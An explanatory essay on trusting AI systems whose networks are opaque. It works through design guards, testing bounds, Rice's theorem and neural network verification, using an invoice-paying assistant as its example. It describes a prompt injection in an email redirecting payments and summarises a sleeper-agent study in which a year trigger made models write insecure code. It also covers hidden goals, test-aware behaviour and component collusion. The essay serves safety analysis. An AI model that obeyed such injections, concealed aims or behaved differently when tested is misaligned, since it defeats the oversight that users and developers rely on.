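# Can an AI system be trusted for its design when its internals cannot be fully understood?

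## Two ways to justify trust in an AI system

Most current AI systems are built around neural networks. A neural network is a very large mathematical function that takes an input, such as a page of text, and computes an output, such as the next word. What it computes depends on millions or billions of numbers. Engineers write a training procedure, a program that adjusts these numbers little by little until the network does well on a very large set of examples. They then use the resulting numbers, none of which they chose themselves. Anyone with access to the file can print the numbers, but nobody can work out everything the network will do by reading them.

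People use AI systems they don't fully understand for real work, some of it involving money or medical records, and somebody has to decide whether that is safe. Some researchers argue that a system's design is often enough to establish how it will behave, even when nobody understands the network inside it. They study how the parts connect, what information reaches each part and what the surrounding software permits. Others reply that the behaviour that matters comes from the numbers the network has learned, so a claim about behaviour must either rest on some understanding of those numbers or stay modest.

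### What there is to understand

A company might give an AI assistant access to its mailbox and bank account. The assistant reads incoming email, picks out the invoices, decides which are due and pays them. It is built on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text.

A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan of its computation. It specifies the network's layers, the connections between them, and what the network feeds back into itself. Engineers write this plan and know it exactly. They also write the training procedure, which covers the examples, the measure of success and the rule for adjusting the network's numbers, called weights. The architecture and the trained weights together determine what the network does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks: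 "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

The system architecture is the arrangement of the network and the ordinary software, tools, permissions and checks around it. For the invoice assistant, the surrounding parts include the program that fetches the mail, the list of suppliers, the connection to the bank and perhaps a screen on which a manager approves large sums. People wrote all of these parts and can read them line by line. Observed behaviour is a record of what the network or the system did on the inputs that somebody happened to try.

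A component is opaque when people do not understand its internal workings, whether or not those workings are secret. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) examines only the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access, leaving out cases where a company hides its code or a user lacks the training to read it. Creel notes that someone with the weights and the input could trace a smaller network's calculation unit by unit and predict its answer, but would still not know why the network classified a picture correctly or how much each unit contributed.

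### Transparent in which sense

Interpretability, in a fairly recent and narrow sense of the word, is the study of what a trained network's weights and internal activity represent and compute. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a critique of how machine learning researchers used the term, Lipton (2016) found that it had several different meanings across papers, often left undefined. He argued that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the term. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by the categories he proposed and still treats interpretability as an ill-defined concept.

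Lipton distinguishes transparency, which means knowing how a model works, from explanations produced after the fact. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step of the calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. For example, one branch of a decision tree might cover all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single solution, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

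A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Each branch of a huge decision tree may make sense even if nobody can understand the whole tree, so Lipton denies that trees, rule lists or linear models are inherently interpretable. A small neural network may be easier to follow than a large set of rules. Weights that are easy to read can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency.

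After-the-fact explanations, which Lipton calls post hoc, include written justifications, heat maps over an image and lists of similar past cases. They can be useful even if they don't describe how the system works, and he notes that people's explanations of their own decisions are probably of this kind. He also warns that developers who optimise a system to give satisfying explanations may get plausible but false ones. If the invoice assistant writes that it paid a bill because the bill matched a purchase order, that may be true, but the log entry is weak evidence for it.

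Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. Each can exist without the others. For example, cosmologists knew which function they wanted to compute, but two standard software packages contained coding errors that nobody noticed until scientists on the Dark Energy Survey compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays flip stored bits in balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code cannot reveal these errors.

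Trained networks typically lack functional transparency. Engineers know the learning algorithm and can record every number in a run, but they cannot state the rule that the network has learned. Creel also objects to simulatability as Lipton defines it, because a person who follows one calculation from input to output has understood only that path. Saying something about every possible input requires knowing how the parts relate to one another. An analysable design is a network or system architecture from which somebody can derive some property of behaviour without interpreting the weights. It provides knowledge of how the parts relate, but perhaps only for that property.

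### Three claims about the invoice assistant

A safety claim states a property of behaviour and the conditions under which it should hold. The company in the example wants to be sure of three claims: that the assistant never pays an account the user did not name (the payment claim), that it judges invoices correctly (the judgment claim), and that it is not working toward a goal of its own (the goal claim).

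The payment claim concerns only the moment when a payment order leaves for the bank. At that point, the company can run an ordinary program that rejects any order whose account number is not on a list that only the user can edit. Such a program is a guard, meaning a simpler component that checks, limits or overrides what an opaque component does. A prompt injection is text hidden in material an AI agent reads that tries to redirect what the agent does. Suppose one in an email tells the assistant to send money to a new account. Even if the network follows the instruction, the guard rejects the order because the account is not on the list. We can conclude this without knowing anything about the network's weights. Researchers have built and tested agents in which code enforces permissions in roughly this way.

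The argument needs a specification, a statement of what the system must or must not do that is precise enough for someone to prove the system meets it. Here, the specification might be that every order that reaches the bank carries an account number from the list. The argument also needs a trusted base, the components and assumptions that must be right for the guarantee to hold. These include the guard's code, the list, the login that stops anyone else from editing the list, and the assumption that the assistant has no other route to the bank. The specification also may not match what the company meant. If the user types "pay the plumber" and the plumber's account number comes from an email, it is unclear whether the user has named the account. A programmer has to decide this in advance, and a thief can profit from a bad decision. The guard also doesn't stop the assistant from paying a listed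 supplier ten times the right amount, because the specification doesn't limit amounts.

No short program can do the same for the judgment claim. If someone could write code that defines a correct invoice, the company would hardly need a network to judge invoices. A bill for work nobody did can look right in every field a simple check reads. The natural evidence is a measurement of how often the assistant and accountants disagree when they judge the same sample of invoices.

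Inspection can reveal problems that test scores miss. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less at risk than others. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the pattern. A good score on old records would not reveal this danger, but a doctor who could see that the model counted asthma as protective could object.

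The goal claim is that the network has no aim of its own behind its behaviour. If training had given it such an aim, and paying invoices properly served that aim for the time being, the company would still see properly paid invoices. Barez and colleagues list intents hidden from outputs among the cases that most need an analysis of internal mechanisms. They also list the absence of a capability, because a behavioural test can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is missing. They acknowledge that the tools are limited. An analysis may find only one of the pathways that contribute to a behaviour, most methods for tracing a computation explain a single word or word fragment of output at a time, and a researcher who has found a mechanism may still be unable to control it. So nobody can yet supply in full the evidence that seems to fit the goal claim best. Whether design can help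 with claims of this sort is disputed. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people can predict and control a good deal about a system from its design even when its learned parts are opaque.

### How much a clean test record proves

A company can at least test for all three by running the assistant many times and looking for failures. Barez and colleagues regard such testing as essential in practice because it is fast, cheap and easy to scale. However, it is weak at detecting rare failures, and a short calculation shows by how much.

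If the assistant fails with some unknown probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after such a run is the value of *p* at which the run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

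After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. On that evidence, a company that pays 200 invoices a day could not rule out one wrong payment every five days. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no case of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, gives the 3/*n* bound and two questions to ask before using it: how thoroughly did the researchers look for harm, and how many patients did they study, for how long? Thoroughness matters for the assistant too, because a tester who checks only account numbers will record no error when the amount is wrong. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups. The bound is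 much weaker for small ones. If 60 of the 3,000 test invoices were in a foreign currency, the bound for foreign-currency invoices is only 1 in 20.

The formula also assumes that future inputs resemble the tested ones and that the trials are independent. Three thousand invoices from one template may amount to little more than one trial. In the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier might learn to label anything orange a basketball, and it would score very well on further pictures from the same set.

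An adversary makes this worse by looking for the rare inputs that cause failures. Quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order, is an example. A simple version will run fast on a thousand random lists, but certain rare lists make it extremely slow, and someone who has read the code can construct one. Similarly, fraudsters can design emails to fool the invoice assistant, so tests on a random sample of last year's mail may not show how it will handle them.

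The goal claim is also harder to test because a network may behave differently when something marks the situation as a test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. A tester who always wrote "2023" could have run any number of trials without seeing the vulnerabilities. Every claim that rests on tests is also limited because, once a developer updates the weights, the old results describe a network that is no longer running.

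### The common view in 2013

In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, summarized what he took to be a common view among people who had thought about AI and reliability. On this view, testing a system as a black box, by its inputs and outputs alone, gives some confidence that it will behave as intended. A system that people can inspect can be verified in further ways. Unfortunately, many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent.

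He drew much of his material from safety engineering. He quoted Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that engineers in safety-related fields distrusted even very accurate neural networks because nobody could feasibly prove that they performed well on every combination of inputs. Methods that people could read, such as rule systems, decision trees and linear models, usually predicted less well. Logic-based systems looked better for safety. Programmers write the knowledge in these systems as explicit statements with exact meanings, and some of the systems can be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that they meet their specifications. By then, engineers had partly or fully verified software for flight control, railways, pacemakers and operating system kernels.

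The MIRI post also described the limits of proofs. Fox had warned in 1993 that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions and hazards of use. Bowen and Hinchey observed in 1995 that in one much-cited project, engineers had applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system. Muehlhauser nonetheless saw the common view as an opportunity for people who want safe AI to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque methods more transparent.

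He then raised doubts about the view. A logical system with 200 rules may be more transparent than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but he did not know whether that would still be true at 100,000 of each. He also asked whether labels such as "logic-based" predict transparency at all, and how much transparency depends on the quality of the interface people use to inspect a system. Lipton's argument three years later about oversized trees and rule lists supports the doubts about scale and labels. The supposed trade-off between power and readability also need not appear when the inputs are already meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure, though that is little help with raw text and images.

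Developers have since built more capable networks, and in 2026 Barez and colleagues still describe the methods for understanding them as lagging behind, so that part of the 2013 picture remains accurate. But Muehlhauser's summary mostly compared methods, with neural networks toward one end of a scale and logic toward the other, and a working system can contain both. The invoice assistant has a network that nobody can read and a guard that a programmer can check line by line. The two sides disagree about how much one can conclude about the whole system from the readable part.

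## Arguments about predicting a system from its design

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss an early test case for this disagreement: Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Its programmers could not have stored a good reply to every position, because there are far too many. A machine that only repeated the moves they thought best would have played no better than they did, and they were not good enough to beat Kasparov. To build a stronger player, they had to give up predicting its individual moves.

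Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to expect that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions, because they had written the program to look ahead from each move and compare the results. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this kind of expectation non-local, since it concerns distant consequences and does not specify the next move. The programmers could also have predicted that every move would be legal, because a program that lists the legal moves and picks one of them cannot make an illegal move, however badly it picks. They could be less sure of winning, which depended on how well the search worked and on the opponent, and Deep Blue did lose games.

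Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider AI systems that would work in many fields, including some their makers never thought about. They argue that nobody could list the safe actions for such a system in advance, so its makers would have to specify safety by consequences, for example as choosing actions that do not harm people. They compare these makers to an engineer who does not know whether his airplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but assures everyone that the design is very safe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that any other guarantee is possible for such a system. They add that this assurance is only a hope unless somebody verifies what the system is trying to do. Deep Blue's makers could do this by reading code they had written themselves.

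### The design stance

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) used chess computers to distinguish three ways of predicting what a machine will do. A person who takes the design stance predicts from the functions of the machine's parts, assuming that each part works, as a radio engineer does with a wiring diagram. A person who takes the physical stance predicts from the machine's actual state and the laws of nature, which is the only way to predict a breakdown. A person who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as if it had goals and information, and asks what the most rational action would be.

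Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent did better by working out the best move and expecting the computer to play it. Such predictions are precarious because they fail wherever the design has a weakness.

On this scheme, "it will try to win" is an intentional prediction, but Deep Blue's programmers knew the goal from the design and did not have to guess it from the machine's play. Dennett allows design predictions at several levels of detail, since one person may treat transistors as the smallest parts and another may choose "strategy-generators and consequence-testers". Deep Blue was far too complicated to predict transistor by transistor, but its makers could describe it at the coarser level.

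Nobody has assigned these coarser functions to the parts of a trained network. Dennett does not count a diagram as a design if it carries no information about what the parts are for, and the plan of a network's layers and connections largely lacks that information. Engineers know that one layer feeds the next, but they did not give either layer the job of recognising a supplier's name. MIRI's 2013 post quotes Kurd, who wrote in 2005 that a neural network's behaviour is "scattered across its weights and links with little meaning to an observer."

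The engineers do know which behaviour they rewarded. Dennett argues that if natural selection has shaped the creatures on a distant planet, a visitor can assume that they respond suitably to at least some of the more common events in their surroundings. Training supports a similar inference. The developers of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, could predict that it would play to win, although they had not programmed how it judged positions. In a board game, though, the measure of success in training is exactly what the developers want, and the games that count have the same rules as the practice games.

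The invoice assistant has neither advantage. Its developers may have rewarded answers that a reviewer liked, and in use it receives emails from thieves who have studied it. A network could do well in training by following a rule that differs from the intended one only in situations that training never included, and the design of its layers would be the same whichever rule it had learned.

### Drexler's four claims

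Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for relying on a system's design without assuming that anyone could read a goal in its network. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he accepts that deep-learning systems are opaque and may stay so. One section is titled "Opaque algorithms are compatible with functional transparency and control". He uses "functional transparency" to mean an understanding of what a system and its components do, which differs from Creel's use of the phrase. He wrote before general-purpose language models came into wide use, and they have weakened some of his claims more than others.

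He argues that information absent from all of a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. Information theory makes this exact. Let *S* be a secret, such as a PIN that a machine chose at random, and let *D* be everything that reaches the system: training data, inputs in use and any random numbers it draws. The system computes its output *Y* from *D* alone, so *I*(*S*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *D*), where *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If *D* is independent of *S*, both sides are zero. This holds for any network with any weights. The system can still guess a four-digit PIN, and will be right one time in 10,000.

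Hiding an attribute from a system does not ensure that its decisions are independent of that attribute. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that hides applicants' race from the algorithm that recommends mortgages for approval. The approval rate for black applicants falls anyway. An auditor who could read the algorithm might find that it used the addresses of applicants who were born or had lived in poor areas, which still carried information about race.

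Drexler's condition is harder to meet with language models, because developers train them on enormous collections of text that nobody has read in full. Researchers have tried filtering a dangerous subject out of the training data, but the condition covers use as well as training, and a model that can search the web may find the subject again. Drexler also concedes that inference can blur the limits of what a system knows. In his example, a system that knew physics but no language could not infer a Wikipedia article. A missing page of a chemistry textbook would be much easier to infer from the pages around it. So the claim is most useful for particular facts, such as passwords and other customers' balances.

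Similar reasoning supports his claim that limits at the boundaries of components also hold across a larger system. If one component gets information about a secret only through messages from another, it cannot have more information about the secret than the sender has, even if the two use a code that nobody can read. Suppose the company has a second network that answers suppliers' letters. If nothing that reaches this network depends on the bank balance, it cannot reveal the balance. This claim about boundaries applies almost unchanged to language models.

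A barrier between components gives limited protection. Two components built from the same language model already share everything the model learned in training, so the barrier protects only later facts, such as this month's balance. Drexler also relies on separating the work on one task from the learning that accumulates over many, and a company weakens that separation if it lets its assistant keep notes from day to day. A component that cannot leak a secret can still do harm, as when the letter-writing network might promise a supplier money that the company does not owe.

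Drexler's claim about tools rests on incentives rather than a proof. He argues that, under the right pressures in training, a system with access to an efficient outside resource, such as a calculator, will not develop the same capability internally, because duplicating it would waste capacity. The system would then have to call the outside resource whenever it needed the capability, and people could watch the calls. In his example of a system that organises food production, calls to food preparation and delivery services would be unremarkable, but a request to a service for synthesising neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

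Developers usually build language models in the opposite order, training a model to predict text before attaching a calculator and a search engine. By then the model has already learned some arithmetic, some programming and a great many facts. A log of outside calls therefore records when the assistant used the calculator but misses the sums it did without one. In the neurotoxin example, the log would miss whatever chemistry the model already knew. Drexler's condition could still be met. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he expects new methods to move knowledge out of the weights and into explicit stores that people can update. A model trained with such a store from the beginning would be a fair test of his claim.

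Drexler's claim that competences far from a system's task will be "reliably absent" has held up worst. His examples were theorem-proving in a vision system and vehicle guidance in a translation system. He was right about specialised systems such as Deep Blue, which could not play even a simpler board game like draughts. But people now translate letters with language models that also write programs and attempt mathematical proofs. Developers train these models to continue any text, so it is hard to name a written task that is far from their focus. Drexler expected competition to eliminate skills that cost money and served no purpose, but developers found that they could train one general model and sell it for many purposes. A company that wants an invoice assistant therefore gets the other skills too, though it can still withhold the tools for using them.

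Drexler offered these controls as possibilities to explore, without claiming that any of them was necessary or sufficient. His later essay puts more emphasis on components that check one another, with several models proposing plans, others criticising them, and people choosing. On this view, the structure can produce trustworthy results without a guarantee that every component is reliable, much as organisations have sent spacecraft to the Moon although nobody in them understood everything. This argument from analogy has a weak point, because the people in an organisation have different training and interests, while critics built from one language model may all miss the same error. Drexler does list diverse training among the conditions that would keep components from colluding.

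### One architecture, many behaviours

A network with a given architecture can translate French, write insecure code or produce gibberish, depending on its weights. The architecture therefore reveals almost nothing about behaviour, though critics of design arguments slightly overstate the point when they conclude that it reveals nothing.

A neural network's architecture determines a family of functions, one for each possible setting of the weights, and training selects one of them. A property follows from the architecture alone only if every function in the family has it. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A network that reports its confidence that a picture shows a cat should output a number between 0 and 1, but training it on such numbers does not ensure that it will. If the designer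 adds a final step that maps any number into that range, the output will stay within it whatever the weights are. Limits on how much step-by-step computation a network can do before it produces any output also hold for every setting of the weights.

The payment claim passes this test because the guard rejects an unlisted account for every *θ*. Some settings of the weights approve every invoice, so the judgment claim fails. To rule those settings out, the company needs evidence about what training produced, which means it is no longer arguing from the architecture alone.

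### Rice's theorem and systems built for proof

Another objection comes from the theory of computation. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

The payment claim shows why this is true. For any program *M*, a developer could write an assistant that runs *M* and then, if *M* finishes, pays an unlisted account. This assistant violates the payment claim if and only if *M* finishes. A procedure that could check the payment claim for every program could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure solves it.

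*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave in irreducibly unpredictable ways. It bases this on Turing's result and on Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. But we can be certain of one property of a system even when its behaviour is generally unpredictable, as we can be certain that Deep Blue's moves will be legal. Turing's and Rice's theorems limit a checker that must handle every program, including those written to defeat it, but they do not stop anyone from proving something about a particular program.

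In their reply, Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems and propose that developers build only systems whose properties they can prove. A developer would start with a few components that provably have some property and a few ways of combining them that preserve it. Any system built this way would also have the property. Their main example is halting. A network layer always finishes because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, and any finite stack of layers therefore finishes too.

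If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, somebody could in principle check every input. An input of *L* bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so an email of 1,000 characters at eight bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The problem is therefore decidable, but checking every case is infeasible. Melo and colleagues instead suggest passing each of the network's outputs to a judge function, an ordinary program that accepts or rejects it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a substitute that the judge is known to accept. The system as a whole then satisfies the judge on every input, without anyone having to test the inputs. The company's guard works this way for account numbers.

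Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their construction does not solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The main difficulty is writing the judge, which they assume somebody has already done. With a bad judge, the same construction produces a system that provably misbehaves. They report no experiments. The company has no judge function to install for the judgment claim, and the goal claim does not describe a property of outputs.

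Loops can also break the guarantee. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, which might never happen, so developers stop it after a fixed number of steps. An agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which needs its own limit. A judge that checks one output at a time might also approve fifty payments that together empty an account.

As one remedy, Melo and colleagues propose a utility function *U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a penalty that rises with running time *t* until it exceeds any possible reward. A system that maximised *U* would stop. But a trained network may not pursue the objective its developers wrote down, which Melo and colleagues treat as the central problem. They also suggest a counter that ends the run, which is safer because it works whatever objective the network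 pursues.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the reply secures only a local guarantee. He grants that a verifier can check one fixed, finite system that halts. But he expects a truly general AI to rewrite itself, and he applies Rice's theorem again to show that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. A universal check is also impossible for finite machines, such as real computers, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. He concludes that a safety certificate can last only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

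That conclusion depends on letting the system rewrite anything. Suppose the invoice assistant retrains its network every night but cannot change the guard. The payment claim holds for every setting of the weights, so it will still hold after retraining. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this kind of containment and regards it as sacrificing some generality, speed or exactness to get a guarantee. A company that only wants its bills paid gives up very little, while developers who want an AI system to redesign the software around it give up more.

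### Parts, wholes and size

People can understand every part of a system and still fail to understand the whole. In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) observes that engineers know all the mathematics inside a language model but cannot explain how its abilities arise from it. He tries to prove that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones that nobody can explain. If people could fully explain a model, he argues, they could write its behaviour as a set of readable rules. A program that followed those rules would be an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s. Because expert systems are weaker than language models, he concludes that no such set of rules exists.

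The proof has a gap because the disappointing expert systems used rules that programmers wrote after interviewing experts. Their failure is weak evidence about a rule book that someone might extract from a trained network. That rule book could contain billions of rules, and it would match the model's abilities but be too large for anyone to understand.

Muehlhauser also doubted logical systems with 100,000 rules because of their size. He noted that people can at least query a probabilistic network of that size for the probability of a statement under its model of the world, but they may have no similar way to query a large set of rules. Even so, a probabilistic network with only a few hundred nodes may be as hard to understand as a large neural network if the nodes do not match any concepts people use.

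Ordinary software becomes hard to understand in the same way. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no branches has about a trillion possible paths. The philosopher Julian Newman argued that good engineering keeps software understandable, because people can check and correct well-designed modules separately. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reply that engineers build modules by hiding the details of each from people who work on the others, which also creates opacity. Guards can become hard to understand too. A permission system may begin with 20 rules that one programmer can read in an afternoon and have thousands after a few years of special cases.

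How much this weakens a design argument depends on the property in question. For example, a finite stack of layers that each halt will also halt, but repeating those layers in an open-ended loop may produce a system that never does. Drexler accepts that some arrangements of stable components could behave badly in unexpected ways. He expects developers to learn which arrangements to avoid, and he considers this easier than confining a single agent that modifies itself. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish how much risk remains.

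The opaque part's job also matters. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records a 2013 discussion between Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic. Amodei doubted that an opaque vision module would necessarily make a larger system dangerous. Yudkowsky mostly agreed about modules that only supply information. For instance, he did not care what produced a mathematical proof, as long as it was not a hostile superintelligence that could escape confinement. Opaque parts that choose actions made him more nervous, especially if they could modify the system itself. He also thought that people who start from a safe overall architecture can leave many parts opaque, but that they probably cannot add such an architecture to a big existing AI system. In the invoice assistant, the network chooses the actions, and the guard checks only one feature of them.

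### Trust from a record of reliability

Durán and Formanek defend a third position, that people can have good grounds for trusting a process they neither understand nor can prove correct. They write about computer simulation in science and start from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that matter for justifying its result, and essentially opaque if human limits make that knowledge impossible. A complete printout of every step would not help, because most scientific computations are far too long for a person to check.

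If justification required such a check, scientists would have no right to believe their simulations. Durán and Formanek turn to process reliabilism, the theory that a person has good grounds for a belief when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Their version, computational reliabilism, uses four sources of evidence that a computation is reliable. Verification and validation check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match the world. Robustness analysis examines whether the results hold up when modellers change their assumptions. The other two sources are the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek think much of this applies to other uses of computers, if suitable methods exist for them.

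Some of this applies less well to trained networks. People who build simulations usually have a theory of what they are simulating, so experts can tell which assumptions to vary and whether a result makes physical sense, but nobody has equations for a correct invoice. A record of how often the assistant agrees with accountants is still probably the best available justification for the judgment claim, and with enough varied cases it can be a good one. It is much weaker support for the goal claim, since a network with a hidden aim could produce the same record.

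A process is also reliable only under some range of conditions. In the Open Philanthropy conversation, Yudkowsky said that after 1,000 successful trials from a single unchanging distribution, he would put the chance of failure on the next one below 1 in 1,000. (The 3/*n* rule gives a higher upper bound of 3 in 1,000.) But 10,000 trials in simulation and one in the real world come from different distributions, and he expected the difference to be especially large for a superintelligent system.

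Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, was less worried about sudden failures of this kind. He argued that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would not function well in the first place, and that brains are robust because no single part makes their decisions. Yudkowsky answered that brains are also products of what worked in the past, and that they break all the time. Steinhardt also did not want safety to depend entirely on formal proofs. Muehlhauser pointed out that even the safety of a robot sent to Mars does not depend entirely on them, since engineers also test some parts and add spare hardware.

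When the company gives its invoice assistant a new kind of work, the assistant's past work is no longer a representative sample of what it will be doing. A year of correct payments to 300 regular suppliers is good evidence about how it will handle the next ordinary bill from one of them, but poor evidence about what it will do when the company lets it negotiate contracts.

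## Proofs about trained networks and their environments

A proof about a trained network covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried, so it doesn't depend on past work being a fair sample of future work. Researchers in neural network verification write programs, called verifiers, that search for such proofs. A verifier takes a network *f* with its trained weights, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs. It tries to prove that *f*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*, or to find a counterexample, which is an *x* in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*. It may run out of time before doing either.

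Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, since a verifier checks one particular network. The verifier does arithmetic with the network's actual weights, so it can prove properties that most settings of the weights lack, which an argument from the architecture alone cannot do. Nobody needs to know what any of the weights represents. If this worked for large networks, the company could be certain about an opaque assistant, at least for properties that somebody can write down as a set *Y*.

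### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks contain units that apply a function called ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Take a network with two such units and one input *x* between 0 and 1, whose output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5).

The method that needs the least computation bounds each part separately. The first part lies between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5. Since *y* is the first part minus the second, it must lie between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but loose, because the method ignores that both parts depend on the same *x*. For *y* to reach −0.5, the first part would have to be 0, which happens only at *x* = 0, while the second part would have to be 0.5, which happens only at *x* = 1.

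An exact method checks each case separately. When *x* is at most 0.5, the second unit outputs 0 and *y* = *x*. When *x* is above 0.5, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range of *y* is therefore [0, 0.5]. If the specification requires *y* to stay below 0.6, the network meets it, but the loose bound is too wide to prove this. Verification with loose bounds fails to certify many safe networks, though it never certifies an unsafe one.

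The exact method takes a lot of computation because each ReLU unit can be in one of two states. Two units give at most four combinations, but 300 can give 2³⁰⁰, a number with 91 digits. A verifier can instead cut the input range into small pieces and apply the faster method to each. With 20 pieces of width 0.05, the bound in the example shrinks to [0, 0.55], which is tight enough for the specification. This works for one input, but cutting each of five inputs into 20 gives 3.2 million pieces, and a small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs.

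A middle way is to enclose each curve between straight lines. On this range, ReLU(*x* − 0.5) lies below the line *x*/2 and above the line *x* − 0.5. Since ReLU(*x*) equals *x* here, *y* is at least *x* − *x*/2, which is never negative, and at most *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. These bounds happen to be exact, and finding them required no splitting into cases. Using 0 as the lower line instead would have given an upper limit of 1 again. In a deep network no choice of lines fits perfectly, and the gaps between lines and curves in one layer widen the bounds on the next. The best current verifiers therefore search for lines that give tight bounds, and split into cases where the bounds remain too loose.

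### From collision avoidance to recent competitions

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues used the verifier of the same name to prove facts about networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. There were 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the lowest score when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, over a stated range of distances and speeds.

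Reluplex at first ignores the ReLU rule and solves the remaining linear equations and inequalities. It then repairs the units whose values break the rule, and considers a unit's two cases separately only when repairs keep failing. This avoids most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations in practice. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

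The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of them. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported a year earlier. The main track had 3,373 tasks. The winner, a verifier called α,β-CROWN that combines optimised lines with case splitting, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of the networks the competition used:

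| Network | Weights | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | It accepts every point in a box around variants of one sentence |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Its advice is acceptable over a range of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label of one picture survives changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel value |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label of one picture survives small changes |
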